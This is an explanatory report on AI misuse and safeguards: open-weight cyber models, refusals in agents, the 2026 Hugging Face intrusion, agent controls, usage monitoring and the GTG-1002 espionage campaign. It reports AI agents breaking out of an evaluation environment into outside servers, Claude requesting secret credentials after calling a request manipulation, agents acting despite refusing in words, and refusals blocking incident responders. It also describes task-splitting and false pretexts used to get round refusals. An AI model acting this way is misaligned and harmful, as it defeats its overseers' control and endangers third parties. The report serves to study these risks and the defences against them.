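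Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3's capabilities, and *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the results. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. In a separate set of 100 tasks that required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 per cent, Mythos Preview in 6 per cent, and Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 in none. These success rates are low, but an attacker can run a model many times and needs only one exploit that works.

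In October, the AI security firm Irregular published tests of longer attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. This is the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models.

By then nobody could use these findings to improve the copies already in circulation. Independent testers can work earlier, as they did with Kimi K3. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of it on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. They could run only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. An assessment at that stage can still lead a willing developer to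 delay the release or change the model.

### Safeguards meant to last in the weights

Some researchers are trying to make weights safer in ways that a later owner can't easily reverse. One approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, rather than teaching a finished model to refuse or forget.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this approach on biological threats. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and used an automated pipeline to remove documents about dangerous biology from the training data for some of them. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training, and the researchers found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. When they then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, the models still showed substantial resistance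 after up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Existing safeguards that developers add after the main training failed more than ten times sooner.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or found with a search tool, so filtering helps most against a user who depends on what the model already knows. The models were also far smaller than GLM-5.3, which has about 320 billion weights. A larger model might be better at inferring missing facts from related ones, which would make filtering less effective.

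Filtering training data works less well for cybersecurity than for biology. A developer can remove specialised texts about pathogens without making the model much worse at most of what customers pay for. But if hacking ability grows out of general programming skill, as Anthropic thinks it did in Mythos Preview, a developer would have to filter out programming itself, which would ruin the model for its main buyers. Leaving out exploit code and security write-ups might make a model slower at hacking, though a good programmer can work out a great deal from the target's source code.

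Tamper-resistant training is meant to protect a safeguard the model has already learned. The developer simulates attackers retraining the model for harmful purposes, then adjusts the weights to make such retraining less effective. But an attacker can choose a form of retraining that the developer didn't simulate, and has as much time as they like to find one. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) mentions a recent preprint that found no current method could withstand every tampering attack.

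These methods can be useful even if they are imperfect. A safeguard that takes weeks of expert work to remove would stop many people who could remove one in an afternoon. But once one person has removed it, they can publish the altered weights, and others can download them without repeating the work. Data filtering has a similar weakness if someone restores the missing knowledge and shares the result.

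### Protection outside the model

Other safeguards target what an attacker needs besides a model. Software patching is the main one in cybersecurity. If a company fixes a flaw and its customers install the update, an attacker can no longer exploit that flaw, whichever model they have. AISI notes that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has already urged organisations to improve their basic security and use AI in their defence. A column in Lawfare argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as strong as Mythos 5 on their desk. It calls the effort to keep dangerous models away from criminals unwinnable and recommends that governments put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into securing public and private systems.

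Patching can itself help attackers, because a published fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. Makers of open-source software often publish a fix before users receive the updated program, and attackers can use the interval, known as the patch gap. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet shipped. Using about $1,000 of computing, the model worked out the flaws and built an attack that could read a user's files and saved passwords when they just opened a web page. It succeeded against six recent Firefox releases.

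This was possible before, but it took scarce expertise. Software makers can respond by shipping fixes sooner after publishing them. That would help users whose browsers update themselves, but it would do much less for hospital equipment, factory controllers and old routers, whose owners may take years to install an update or may never receive one.

In biology, an attacker has to turn information into physical material, which gives defenders another place to intervene. Laboratories usually order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, many of which check each order against lists of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening works equally well whether the customer consulted Claude, a private copy of an open-weight model or a textbook. It is voluntary in many countries, so a determined customer can look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

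Desktop synthesisers create the same problem for DNA screening that open weights create for AI safeguards. These machines make DNA in the buyer's laboratory, so no outside company has to see the order. A manufacturer can build screening into the machine or require it to contact a server before each job. Either way, the safeguard depends on equipment the user owns, and a skilled user might disable the screening or block the connection. But people can't copy a machine over the internet as they can open weights, so the manufacturer can check each buyer and keep a record of where its machines went. Some machines also need special chemicals, whose suppliers could check customers too.

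### The argument over open weights

Anthropic and AISI both stress that no one can recall published weights, but their interests differ. Anthropic sells access to closed models and loses business when customers switch to cheaper open ones, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger of GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues do, however, also say the model can help defenders. OpenAI has similar interests to Anthropic, and its president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with strong cyber skills three days after Z.ai's announcement. AISI, which has no product to sell, lists many benefits of open weights, including private hosting, lower cost and safety research that it carries out itself. It recommends combining several safeguards rather than banning publication.

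In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe says he thinks that attackers gain most from privacy. He writes that criminal groups could use private agents across many parts of their work, with one person supervising several agents as they break into networks and spread through them. Someone who does this with a hosted model risks losing the account or being reported. Saxe also objects that the restrictions on Mythos kept the strongest tool from many defenders while criminals could run GLM-5.2 freely.

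Nathan Lambert, the researcher who thought people overstated the effect of distillation, argued against alarm in an October essay, *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. According to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), the essay's main evidence was that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded DeepLearning.AI, also points to the lack of attributed attacks and to what defenders gain.

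The GLM models have already helped defenders. Z.ai says they have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel. The company also offers free scans to the maintainers of open-source projects. The AI platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate an intrusion in July after American models refused to help. A bank or hospital that can't send its source code to an outside company can examine it with a model running on its own machines.

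Supporters of open models also have interests at stake. Z.ai earned only $105 million in 2025, but CAISI reports that its market value rose from $7 billion at its January listing to about $65 billion in July. Open releases bring the company developers and attention. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more American open models, and his company sells chips to the people who run them. Lambert has built open models at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, and Ng teaches developers and invests in start-ups that benefit from cheap models. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute argues, on grounds other than security, that open models help prevent a few companies from controlling the technology.

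The evidence changed somewhat later in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsiders the issue after a wave of critical flaws that some people called "Black October". The best known, PHP2Shell, affected PHP, the programming language most websites use. Lambert describes this as when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, but sees the heavy workload of emergency security teams as a sign that the system is working. He also mentions a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but considers the cryptocurrency industry a poor guide because thefts were common there long before AI.

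These events provide little evidence about open weights. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers found the PHP flaws in audits that used closed models from OpenAI and Google. By 26 October, according to SC Media UK, attackers had exploited a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks. The closest known case involving open tools came in August, when researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Open-source agents can run on either open or closed models, so the attackers may not have used open weights. No public report up to early December has tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3.

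The lack of attacks attributed to GLM-5.3 is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a hosted model. When attackers use Claude or ChatGPT, the provider has records and may publish what it finds. When they use a private copy of GLM-5.3, investigators have only the traces left on the victim's systems, which may not reveal which model wrote the code, or whether a model wrote it. Criminals also need time to build new tools into their work. The lack of attributed attacks does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but it can't show how much ordinary crime the model has made easier.

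Much of the practical disagreement is about what a restriction could still achieve. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. American rules could bind American developers and the cloud companies that host Chinese models for American customers, but they would not remove GLM-5.3 from anyone's private computer. Moonshot also released a stronger open-weight model in November. A rule agreed with China could cover future releases from both countries, but it would have to take effect before developers published the weights.

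## Refusals in agents and the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused far less often as an agent than in chat, partly because the agent tasks stated no criminal purpose. But refusals can also weaken when a model starts using tools, even if nobody has tampered with its weights.

In chat, the harm is usually visible in the request, as when a user asks for an e-mail that tricks a pensioner out of her savings. The model can only produce text, so a person still has to send the e-mail and has time to reconsider. Even a refusal halfway through the reply is useful, because the user gets only half an e-mail. An agent might write the e-mail, find the pensioner's address and send it, and a refusal after that can't stop the e-mail from reaching her.

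### A surprise party in five tool calls

Suppose an office assistant built on a language model has instructions not to help anyone organise a surprise party for Priya, who hates them. A colleague who types "plan a surprise party for Priya" gets a refusal. The colleague then gives the assistant five errands:

1. Look up when Priya's Friday meeting ends.
2. Book the kitchen for the half hour after that.
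3. Order a cake for twelve.
4. Ask the rest of the team to be in the kitchen five minutes early.
5. Invite Priya to a budget review in the kitchen.

The assistant carries out each errand with a tool call, a structured instruction to another program such as the calendar or the bakery's order form. It checks calendars and books rooms all day for good reasons, and none of the five calls refers to a party. Anyone who saw all five would guess the plan, but someone who saw them one at a time could prevent the party only by blocking something like all cake orders, which would make the assistant much less useful.

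The plan can be hard to see even if nobody is hiding it. If the assistant passes the cake order to a second agent, that agent receives only the order.

Some real harms have the same structure. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of logging in to a website. Helping someone log in is ordinary, but helping them repeatedly guess the password to another person's account is not.

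### Tests of refusals with tools

Two sets of tests from 2024 compared refusals in chat with refusals in agents. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 openly malicious tasks in eleven categories, including fraud and harassment, and variations that bring the total to 440. Each task requires two to eight tools, often in a particular order. The tools are simulated, so if an agent sends a threatening message, nobody receives it. Without a jailbreak, Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1 per cent of the tasks, GPT-4o 48.9 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85.2 per cent.

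The researchers also wrote chat versions of 76 tasks that a model could answer in one reply, to separate the effect of tools from that of the subject matter. GPT-4o refused 72.7 per cent of the chat versions and 50.0 per cent of the agent versions. The difference was smaller for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which refused 95.5 per cent of the chat versions and 88.6 per cent of the agent versions.

Kumar and colleagues found a much larger gap with BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful behaviours for testing browser agents, mostly on imitation websites. When asked directly, GPT-4o attempted 12 per cent of the behaviours as a chatbot and 74 per cent as a browser agent. Agents built on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 attempted only 11 and 10 per cent, so not every model showed a large gap.

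To test whether the long web pages that browser agents have to process explained the result, the researchers put a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens before the chat requests. Only Gemini 1.5 became more compliant. The researchers suspect that refusal training included too few browser tasks. Several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, refused most requests to write harmful content, and most of the tasks they did attempt involved harmful clicks and form entries. In some runs, the agent apologised and said it couldn't help, but then carried on with the task.

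Refusal rates depend heavily on the tasks tested. In *SafeArena* (2025), another test of web agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about 58 per cent of directly worded harmful requests, a far smaller share than in AgentHarm. Qwen-2-VL-72B, an open-weight model, rarely refused.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 17,420 runs in fields such as finance, law and education. It counted a run as safe if the model attempted no forbidden tool call, whatever the model wrote to the user. Most of the harmful requests used jailbreaks. With neutral instructions, 80 per cent of Claude's runs were safe, compared with 21 to 33 per cent for the other five models.

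Claude's lead came largely from calling tools less often. Across the six models, only 11 to 24 per cent of runs with at least one tool call were safe. The standard for safety was strict, because in most of the fields any call to a tool that held sensitive data counted as forbidden.

The models sometimes refused in words after making the forbidden call. When GPT-5.2's instructions encouraged it to use tools, 79.3 per cent of its written refusals accompanied a forbidden call, compared with 7.2 per cent for Claude. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the message that followed the last tool call, so in some of these cases the model may have detected the problem late. A late refusal can still prevent the agent from showing a patient's record to the user, but it can't undo the export of a document.

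Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) isolated the failure more precisely in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They gave five open-weight models matching requests with and without tools, then considered only the harmful requests that each model had refused in chat. Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of 384, but with tools it made an unsafe call on roughly 150 of those it had refused, or 52 per cent. The other four models did so on 10 to 29 per cent of the requests they had refused. Command R had the lowest rate, but it called a tool on only 11 per cent of all the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

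The researchers then looked for a cause inside the models. Earlier work had linked refusal to a pattern in a model's activations. This pattern was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and its strength helped to predict unsafe calls in all five. Given one safe and one unsafe run, choosing the run with the weaker pattern as the unsafe one was correct 76 to 86 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

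Restoring the refusal signal to its chat level prevented between 13 and 90 per cent of the unsafe tool calls, depending on the model. In most of these cases, the model stopped calling tools rather than finding a safer way to use them. Stronger adjustments removed nearly all the unsafe calls but also suppressed harmless tool use or made the output worse. A stronger refusal signal can stop an agent from acting, but the agent also has to learn which actions are acceptable.

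Written instructions help, and a business can add them without retraining the model. When Cartagena and Teixeira told the models to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool, GPT-5.2's share of safe runs rose from 31 to 73 per cent. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, safety instructions cut Gemma 3 27B's failure rate from 25 to 3 per cent, but Qwen3-14B's was still 39 per cent, down from 63.

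None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026, whose developers have had time to add agent tasks to their refusal training. Still, the results show that developers can't assume good refusals in chat will carry over to agent tasks.

### Locked out during an intrusion

In July 2026, refusals hindered the victim of a cyberattack, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had reached outside systems, including Hugging Face's production servers, while being evaluated with reduced refusals.

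Hugging Face's security team did not know whose models were responsible for the intrusion when it began to investigate. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published five days before OpenAI's statement, an AI system that sorts security alerts had flagged the intrusion. The team then wanted to use AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, so that they could reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity.

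Hugging Face's team first sent this material, which included real attack commands and exploit code, to leading hosted models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours rather than the days it says such work would usually take.

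Running the model in-house also kept the attack data, including the credentials in it, on Hugging Face's own systems. The company was revoking the stolen credentials, but the analysis was partly meant to find out which ones the intruder had touched. To use an outside provider's model, the team would have had to send the log before knowing which credentials in it still worked.

Even people with full access to Hugging Face's servers had trouble telling harmless code from harmful code. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training organisation SANS, reports that the company rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Its team could not distinguish pieces of benchmark code left by the intruding agents from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. A safeguard that checks only the text of a request has much less information than that team had.

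### Whether the refusals failed

From the responders' point of view, the refusals failed because they delayed the victim while the attacker worked without restrictions. Hugging Face calls this "the asymmetry problem". However, the incident can't show whether ordinary refusals would have stopped the attack, because OpenAI had made its models refuse less in order to measure what they could do.

The same safeguards also interrupt much more routine work. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes a request to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to point out interesting patterns in some new settings for Git, a tool that tracks changes to software. Claude Code returned an error message about a possible breach of Anthropic's usage policy. Such an error delays routine work by a few minutes, but a block during an intrusion can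 delay the response by hours while the attacker still has access.

Another view is that the safeguards worked as designed but lacked the information they needed. Anthropic warns on its help pages that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis by unverified users. An earlier help page describes "high risk dual use" work, which the company blocks even though it has legitimate defensive uses. An attack log contains the same text whether the victim or the attacker submits it, and an attacker might also want help working out which of several thousand attempts succeeded. Hugging Face accepts much of this and says its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

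This explanation seems the most accurate, but it does not excuse the result. Security teams handle malicious code every day, so a provider can predict that a filter based on content alone will block them. The filter could still be worthwhile if it stops enough attackers, but the Hugging Face case provides no evidence of how many it stops.

Verified access provides some of the missing information. Anthropic's Defense Access tier now covers the kind of analysis Hugging Face needed, and OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme after the intrusion.

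But a company needs this approval before an attack, when it may not expect to need it. Anthropic was already running a verification programme in April, three months before the intrusion, but a team in the middle of an emergency has little time to apply. Lee advises security teams to test an open-weight model in advance, writing, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." A post-mortem of the incident that he co-wrote makes the same recommendation.

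Verification may also leave some refusals in place, because an account setting can switch off a classifier but not a refusal learned in training. Public accounts of the incident use "refused" and "blocked" loosely, so it is unclear how many of the failures came from Anthropic's classifiers and how many from the models' training. Verified customers who use a hosted model still have to send their logs, with any passwords in them, to another company.

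Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". His company distributes open models and benefits when people use them, but its own experience supports his argument. Many hospitals and small businesses lack the staff and hardware that allowed Hugging Face to switch models during the attack.

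### Controls on what an agent can do

A refusal is a response to a harmful request, but an agent can also cause harm while working on a task its developer approved. OpenAI had asked its models to solve a cybersecurity test, and nobody had told them to break into another company. Anthropic later found incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations in which three Claude models may have reached the internet. Those models had their safety training but ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring.

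Whoever runs an agent can limit its actions directly, without relying on the model to decline. The main options differ in what they require:

| Control | Where it runs | Information it needs | Who can change it | Whose help it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | In the model | The conversation so far | The developer, or anyone with the weights | Nobody's, while the weights stay unaltered |
| Limited permissions | In the tools and network around the agent | Which actions the job requires | Whoever runs the agent | The people who manage those tools |
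| Human approval | Between the agent and its tools | What an action would do | Whoever runs the agent | A reviewer who understands the action |
| Checks on sequences | In a separate monitor | The agent's full record of actions | Whoever runs the monitor | Staff with authority to stop the agent |

Permissions can block an action even if the model tries to take it. If the office assistant can read calendars but can't send e-mail, it can't lure Priya to the kitchen. Cartagena and Teixeira ran their tasks with and without software that blocked forbidden tool calls and removed personal data from the tools' output. Under neutral instructions, the share of runs in which a model revealed personal data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points with the software on. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often with the software as without it.

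In one run, Claude correctly identified a request as attempted manipulation in its working notes and wrote that it should not comply. It then reasoned that the tools had their own access controls, which could determine what the user was allowed to do. Claude requested four secret credentials, and the software blocked the attempt. Without that software, Claude would have obtained the credentials, because the tools had no other controls.

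To set permissions well, a business has to work out in advance what the agent's job requires. It also has to stop the agent getting round the limits, which is harder. OpenAI's test environment had no direct internet access, but the company's models got out through a supporting service. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a stricter arrangement, in which high-risk code runs inside isolated virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, so a fault in one layer should not be enough to let an agent out. Few businesses could build and maintain such a system themselves, but many could give an agent read-only access or a spending limit.

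Human approval covers some cases that permissions can't anticipate. The agent prepares an action, such as a payment or a deletion, and waits for a person to confirm it. This restores the pause that chat provides, but only if the agent asks rarely enough for people to pay attention. According to Forlini, the intruding agents took about 17,600 actions, which a reviewer spending ten seconds on each would have needed about 49 hours to check.

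Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has an "auto-review" mode that reduces this burden. A second model examines tool calls that require elevated permissions before they run, and either blocks risky ones or asks the user about them. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested from the incident. But when the reviewer asks, a user who doesn't know what a command does will probably approve it to get the job finished.

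Permissions and approval may not reveal a plan made up of ordinary steps. Cartagena and Teixeira point out this weakness in their own blocking software, which checks each call separately. They cite research in which individually harmless calls combined into harmful sequences more than 90 per cent of the time. A monitor that keeps the whole history is more likely to connect the kitchen booking, the cake and the false budget review.

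OpenAI now monitors its models' working notes, tool calls and sequences of activity during training and evaluation. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, but it made that judgement with hindsight, after improving the system because of the incident.

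On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a security tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious network activity from the same type of evaluation. Staff traced the activity to the agents but advised that there was no need to stop the run. Lee's post-mortem recommends that every agent have a named human owner and that someone be authorized in advance to shut it down.

A business can use all of these controls with an open-weight model as well as a hosted one, because they work outside the weights. They can protect the business from an agent's mistakes and from outsiders who try to hijack the agent. They do little against a person who runs an agent to cause harm, since that person can grant every permission and approve every action. If the agent is hosted, the provider can still examine the account's activity. If it runs on private hardware, the remaining limits are the defenses of the systems it tries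 to enter, such as passwords and security teams.

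## Usage monitoring and the 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude

Usage monitoring can connect requests that look harmless one at a time by comparing an exchange with the same user's earlier requests, or with nearly identical requests from other accounts. The provider also needs a way to decide which stored records a person should read.

### From a flag to a ban

Monitoring usually starts with the classifiers that screen single exchanges. These can block a reply and flag the account for later review. If the provider has kept old conversations, it can also run a new classifier over them, so staff who discover a trick in October may find earlier uses of it in September's logs.

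Classifiers find only the kinds of misuse that someone has thought to look for. Anthropic built Clio, a system it described in December 2024, partly to find other kinds. Clio uses a model to summarise each conversation, then groups conversations with similar summaries. A model titles each group, leaving out personal details, and Clio discards groups that contain too few people. An analyst might see the title "writing marketing copy for websites" and a count, but none of the conversations. Anthropic reported that Clio had exposed a network of accounts using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Because Clio discards small groups to protect privacy, it would probably miss one person planning a poisoning.

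Investigators then look for links between accounts, such as a shared payment card or network address. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a new account whose logins came through the same proxies (servers that hide where traffic comes from) as those of a group of accounts the company had already banned.

Usage monitoring eventually requires a person to read conversations with the model. For its most capable models, Anthropic lets only a small set of approved reviewers read them, for example after an automated flag, and records each time they do so in a log they can't alter. If the reviewers confirm misuse, the company bans the accounts it can link to the offender. It may also warn victims, the authorities and other AI companies.

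### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a provider handles a million conversations, of which 10 are harmful. Its classifier catches 90 per cent of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones.

- Harmful conversations flagged: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- Harmless conversations flagged: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of flags that are correct: 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9 per cent

Only about one flag in 112 is correct, even though the classifier judges 99.9 per cent of all conversations correctly. Harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones. The classifier also misses one harmful conversation in ten, and a reviewer who spent five minutes on each flag would need 84 hours to find the other nine.

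The assumed error rate is realistic. Anthropic's combined system for stopping jailbreaks refused 0.05 per cent of harmless queries, a rate that would still produce 500 false alarms here. Catching all ten harmful conversations would add only one correct flag. Cutting the error rate to 0.001 per cent would make nearly half the flags correct, but a classifier adjusted to flag so few harmless conversations would usually miss more of the harmful ones.

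Linking conversations to accounts can help much more. Suppose the million conversations come from 100,000 accounts with ten each, and all the harmful conversations come from one account. That account would get about nine flags. If the false alarms fell at random, only four or five innocent accounts would get two or more flags, and probably none would get three.

In practice, false alarms aren't random, because a virologist or a malware analyst may set off the same classifier every day. An attacker can also spread the ten conversations over ten accounts. Each would then have at most one flag, like a thousand innocent accounts, and investigators would need a shared payment card or proxy to link the ten.

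### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that was using Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic spent ten days investigating the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the organisations affected.

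The operators had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a server or trying a password, so no single job revealed the plan. Together, these tactics got them past Claude's refusals for long enough to start the campaign. According to Anthropic, the sustained attack eventually triggered detection. At its peak the operation made several requests a second, faster than any person could type. Claude was also reading far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was sorting stolen files rather than explaining things to a reader.

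Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, building an exploit and using it to enter a network, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People also chose the targets and decided which data to steal. Anthropic based its estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, but does not say what it counted. If it had counted important decisions, the human share would be much larger. Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

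Several security specialists doubted this account. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes Daniel Card, who called it "a marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler, the founder of Phobos Group, who did not believe that attackers could get models to do what nobody else could. Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as server addresses, that other organisations can search for in their own systems. The Stack reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies already in the market. Such rules could have hurt Meta, which had published open-weight models.

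The lack of indicators is the most serious of these objections, because without them outsiders could not search their own logs for the campaign. Anthropic's September 2026 report does include addresses and domain names for several later operations. The doubts about autonomy now look weaker, because by July 2026 the most capable American models could complete most of AISI's simulated network attack. Those models are much newer than the ones GTG-1002 used, so the result makes Anthropic's claim more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

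By Anthropic's own account, monitoring cut the campaign short only after some intrusions had succeeded. There were also signs that the group had passed its access on to other teams. Closing a Claude account doesn't remove an intruder from a victim's network, so the warnings to victims may have mattered as much as the bans.

### Biological research in the September 2026 disclosure

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases of research that could help develop biological weapons. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no company had previously published such evidence about its own products.

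The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Such work can help people design vaccines, but according to the application, it would be done at a military research institute. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic's staff still investigated because the combination of subject and institution worried them.

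They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform sent requests through servers in the United States and used a service with zero data retention, meaning the provider keeps no prompts or replies after answering. This hid the content of the scientists' requests. But the platform's developers were also using Claude to write their software, through accounts without that protection, so Anthropic could see what they were building. The software included a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

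Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with governments and the other AI companies affected. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. Its customers still reached Claude through partners with zero data retention. Claude wrote much of the code for rerouting biology questions, which the developers presented as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

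Classifiers had less effect in the other four cases:

- A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu viruses to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked this subject, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic thinks gave only limited, mostly clerical help.
- A customer of a reseller had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, and the classifiers did not block it. This was the account whose proxies led back to earlier bans.
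- Two researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, largely for stated medical purposes. Anthropic's classifier let most of this through by design, because its purpose is to keep novices away from known biological weapons. One researcher asked Claude to keep the identity of the toxins vague in progress reports.

In most of the cases of possible biological weapons work, Claude gave some help before Anthropic closed the accounts, although the headlines in The New York Times (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*) and Fox Business (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*) emphasise blocking. Anthropic also based several of the bans on its rule against using Claude from unsupported countries, and a breach of that rule is easier to establish than the purpose of an experiment.

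Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It withholds their names, institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check its judgement. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, called the findings "chilling examples", according to The New York Times. But when Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

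The false-alarm calculation assumes that a reviewer who reads a flagged conversation can tell whether it is harmful. In these cases, investigators could read exactly what a scientist had asked and still not know what the work was for. Anthropic concludes that it should offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users whose institutions it has verified, and that it needs to retain data to detect misuse. Both conclusions support policies the company had already adopted for other reasons, but the chikungunya case does show what zero retention can hide.

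### Agents, stolen keys and private copies

Agents greatly increase the amount of activity a provider has to examine. In a distillation campaign that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, traffic reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. The speed of GTG-1002 helped show that a machine was doing the work, but speed is becoming less useful as evidence because a company with a few dozen agents working on its software may also send several requests a second.

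People can also divide a project among several models, leaving each provider with only part of the evidence. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks in April 2026, these characters talked to at least 25,000 real users. A small model from another developer suggested replies for hired workers, and a third model produced profile pictures. Claude's instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app and contained no sign that the studio advertised its service as fully human. Anthropic shared its findings with the other AI companies, which might otherwise have seen only harmless-looking chat suggestions and portraits.

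Stolen API keys create a different problem, because the attacker's requests appear under an honest customer's name. A French-speaking hacktivist used Claude against European political parties for a month using only stolen keys. The hacktivist's software rotated the keys so that its requests blended in with the key owners' requests. To detect this, a provider needs to know what each customer's normal activity looks like.

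Developers cannot monitor how people use private copies of a model like GLM-5.3, though the maker of a closed on-device model could have the device send reports. Some of the people Anthropic banned were already using tools it could not monitor. A Chinese defence researcher who built software for suppressing air defences had connected it to a self-hosted model. Engineers in Yemen who used Claude to write guidance software for rockets had made an offline simulation toolkit that didn't need Claude. Anthropic could cut off their access to Claude but could not track what happened to the projects afterwards.

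### Who keeps the records

Zero-retention contracts limit monitoring even when the provider hosts the model. Classifiers still work because they use only the exchange in progress, but the provider can't compare exchanges from different weeks if it has kept none of them.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends the company's 30-day retention rule to its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models without retention for internal applications, but they are meant to move later to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the system that stores monitoring data in the customer's cloud.

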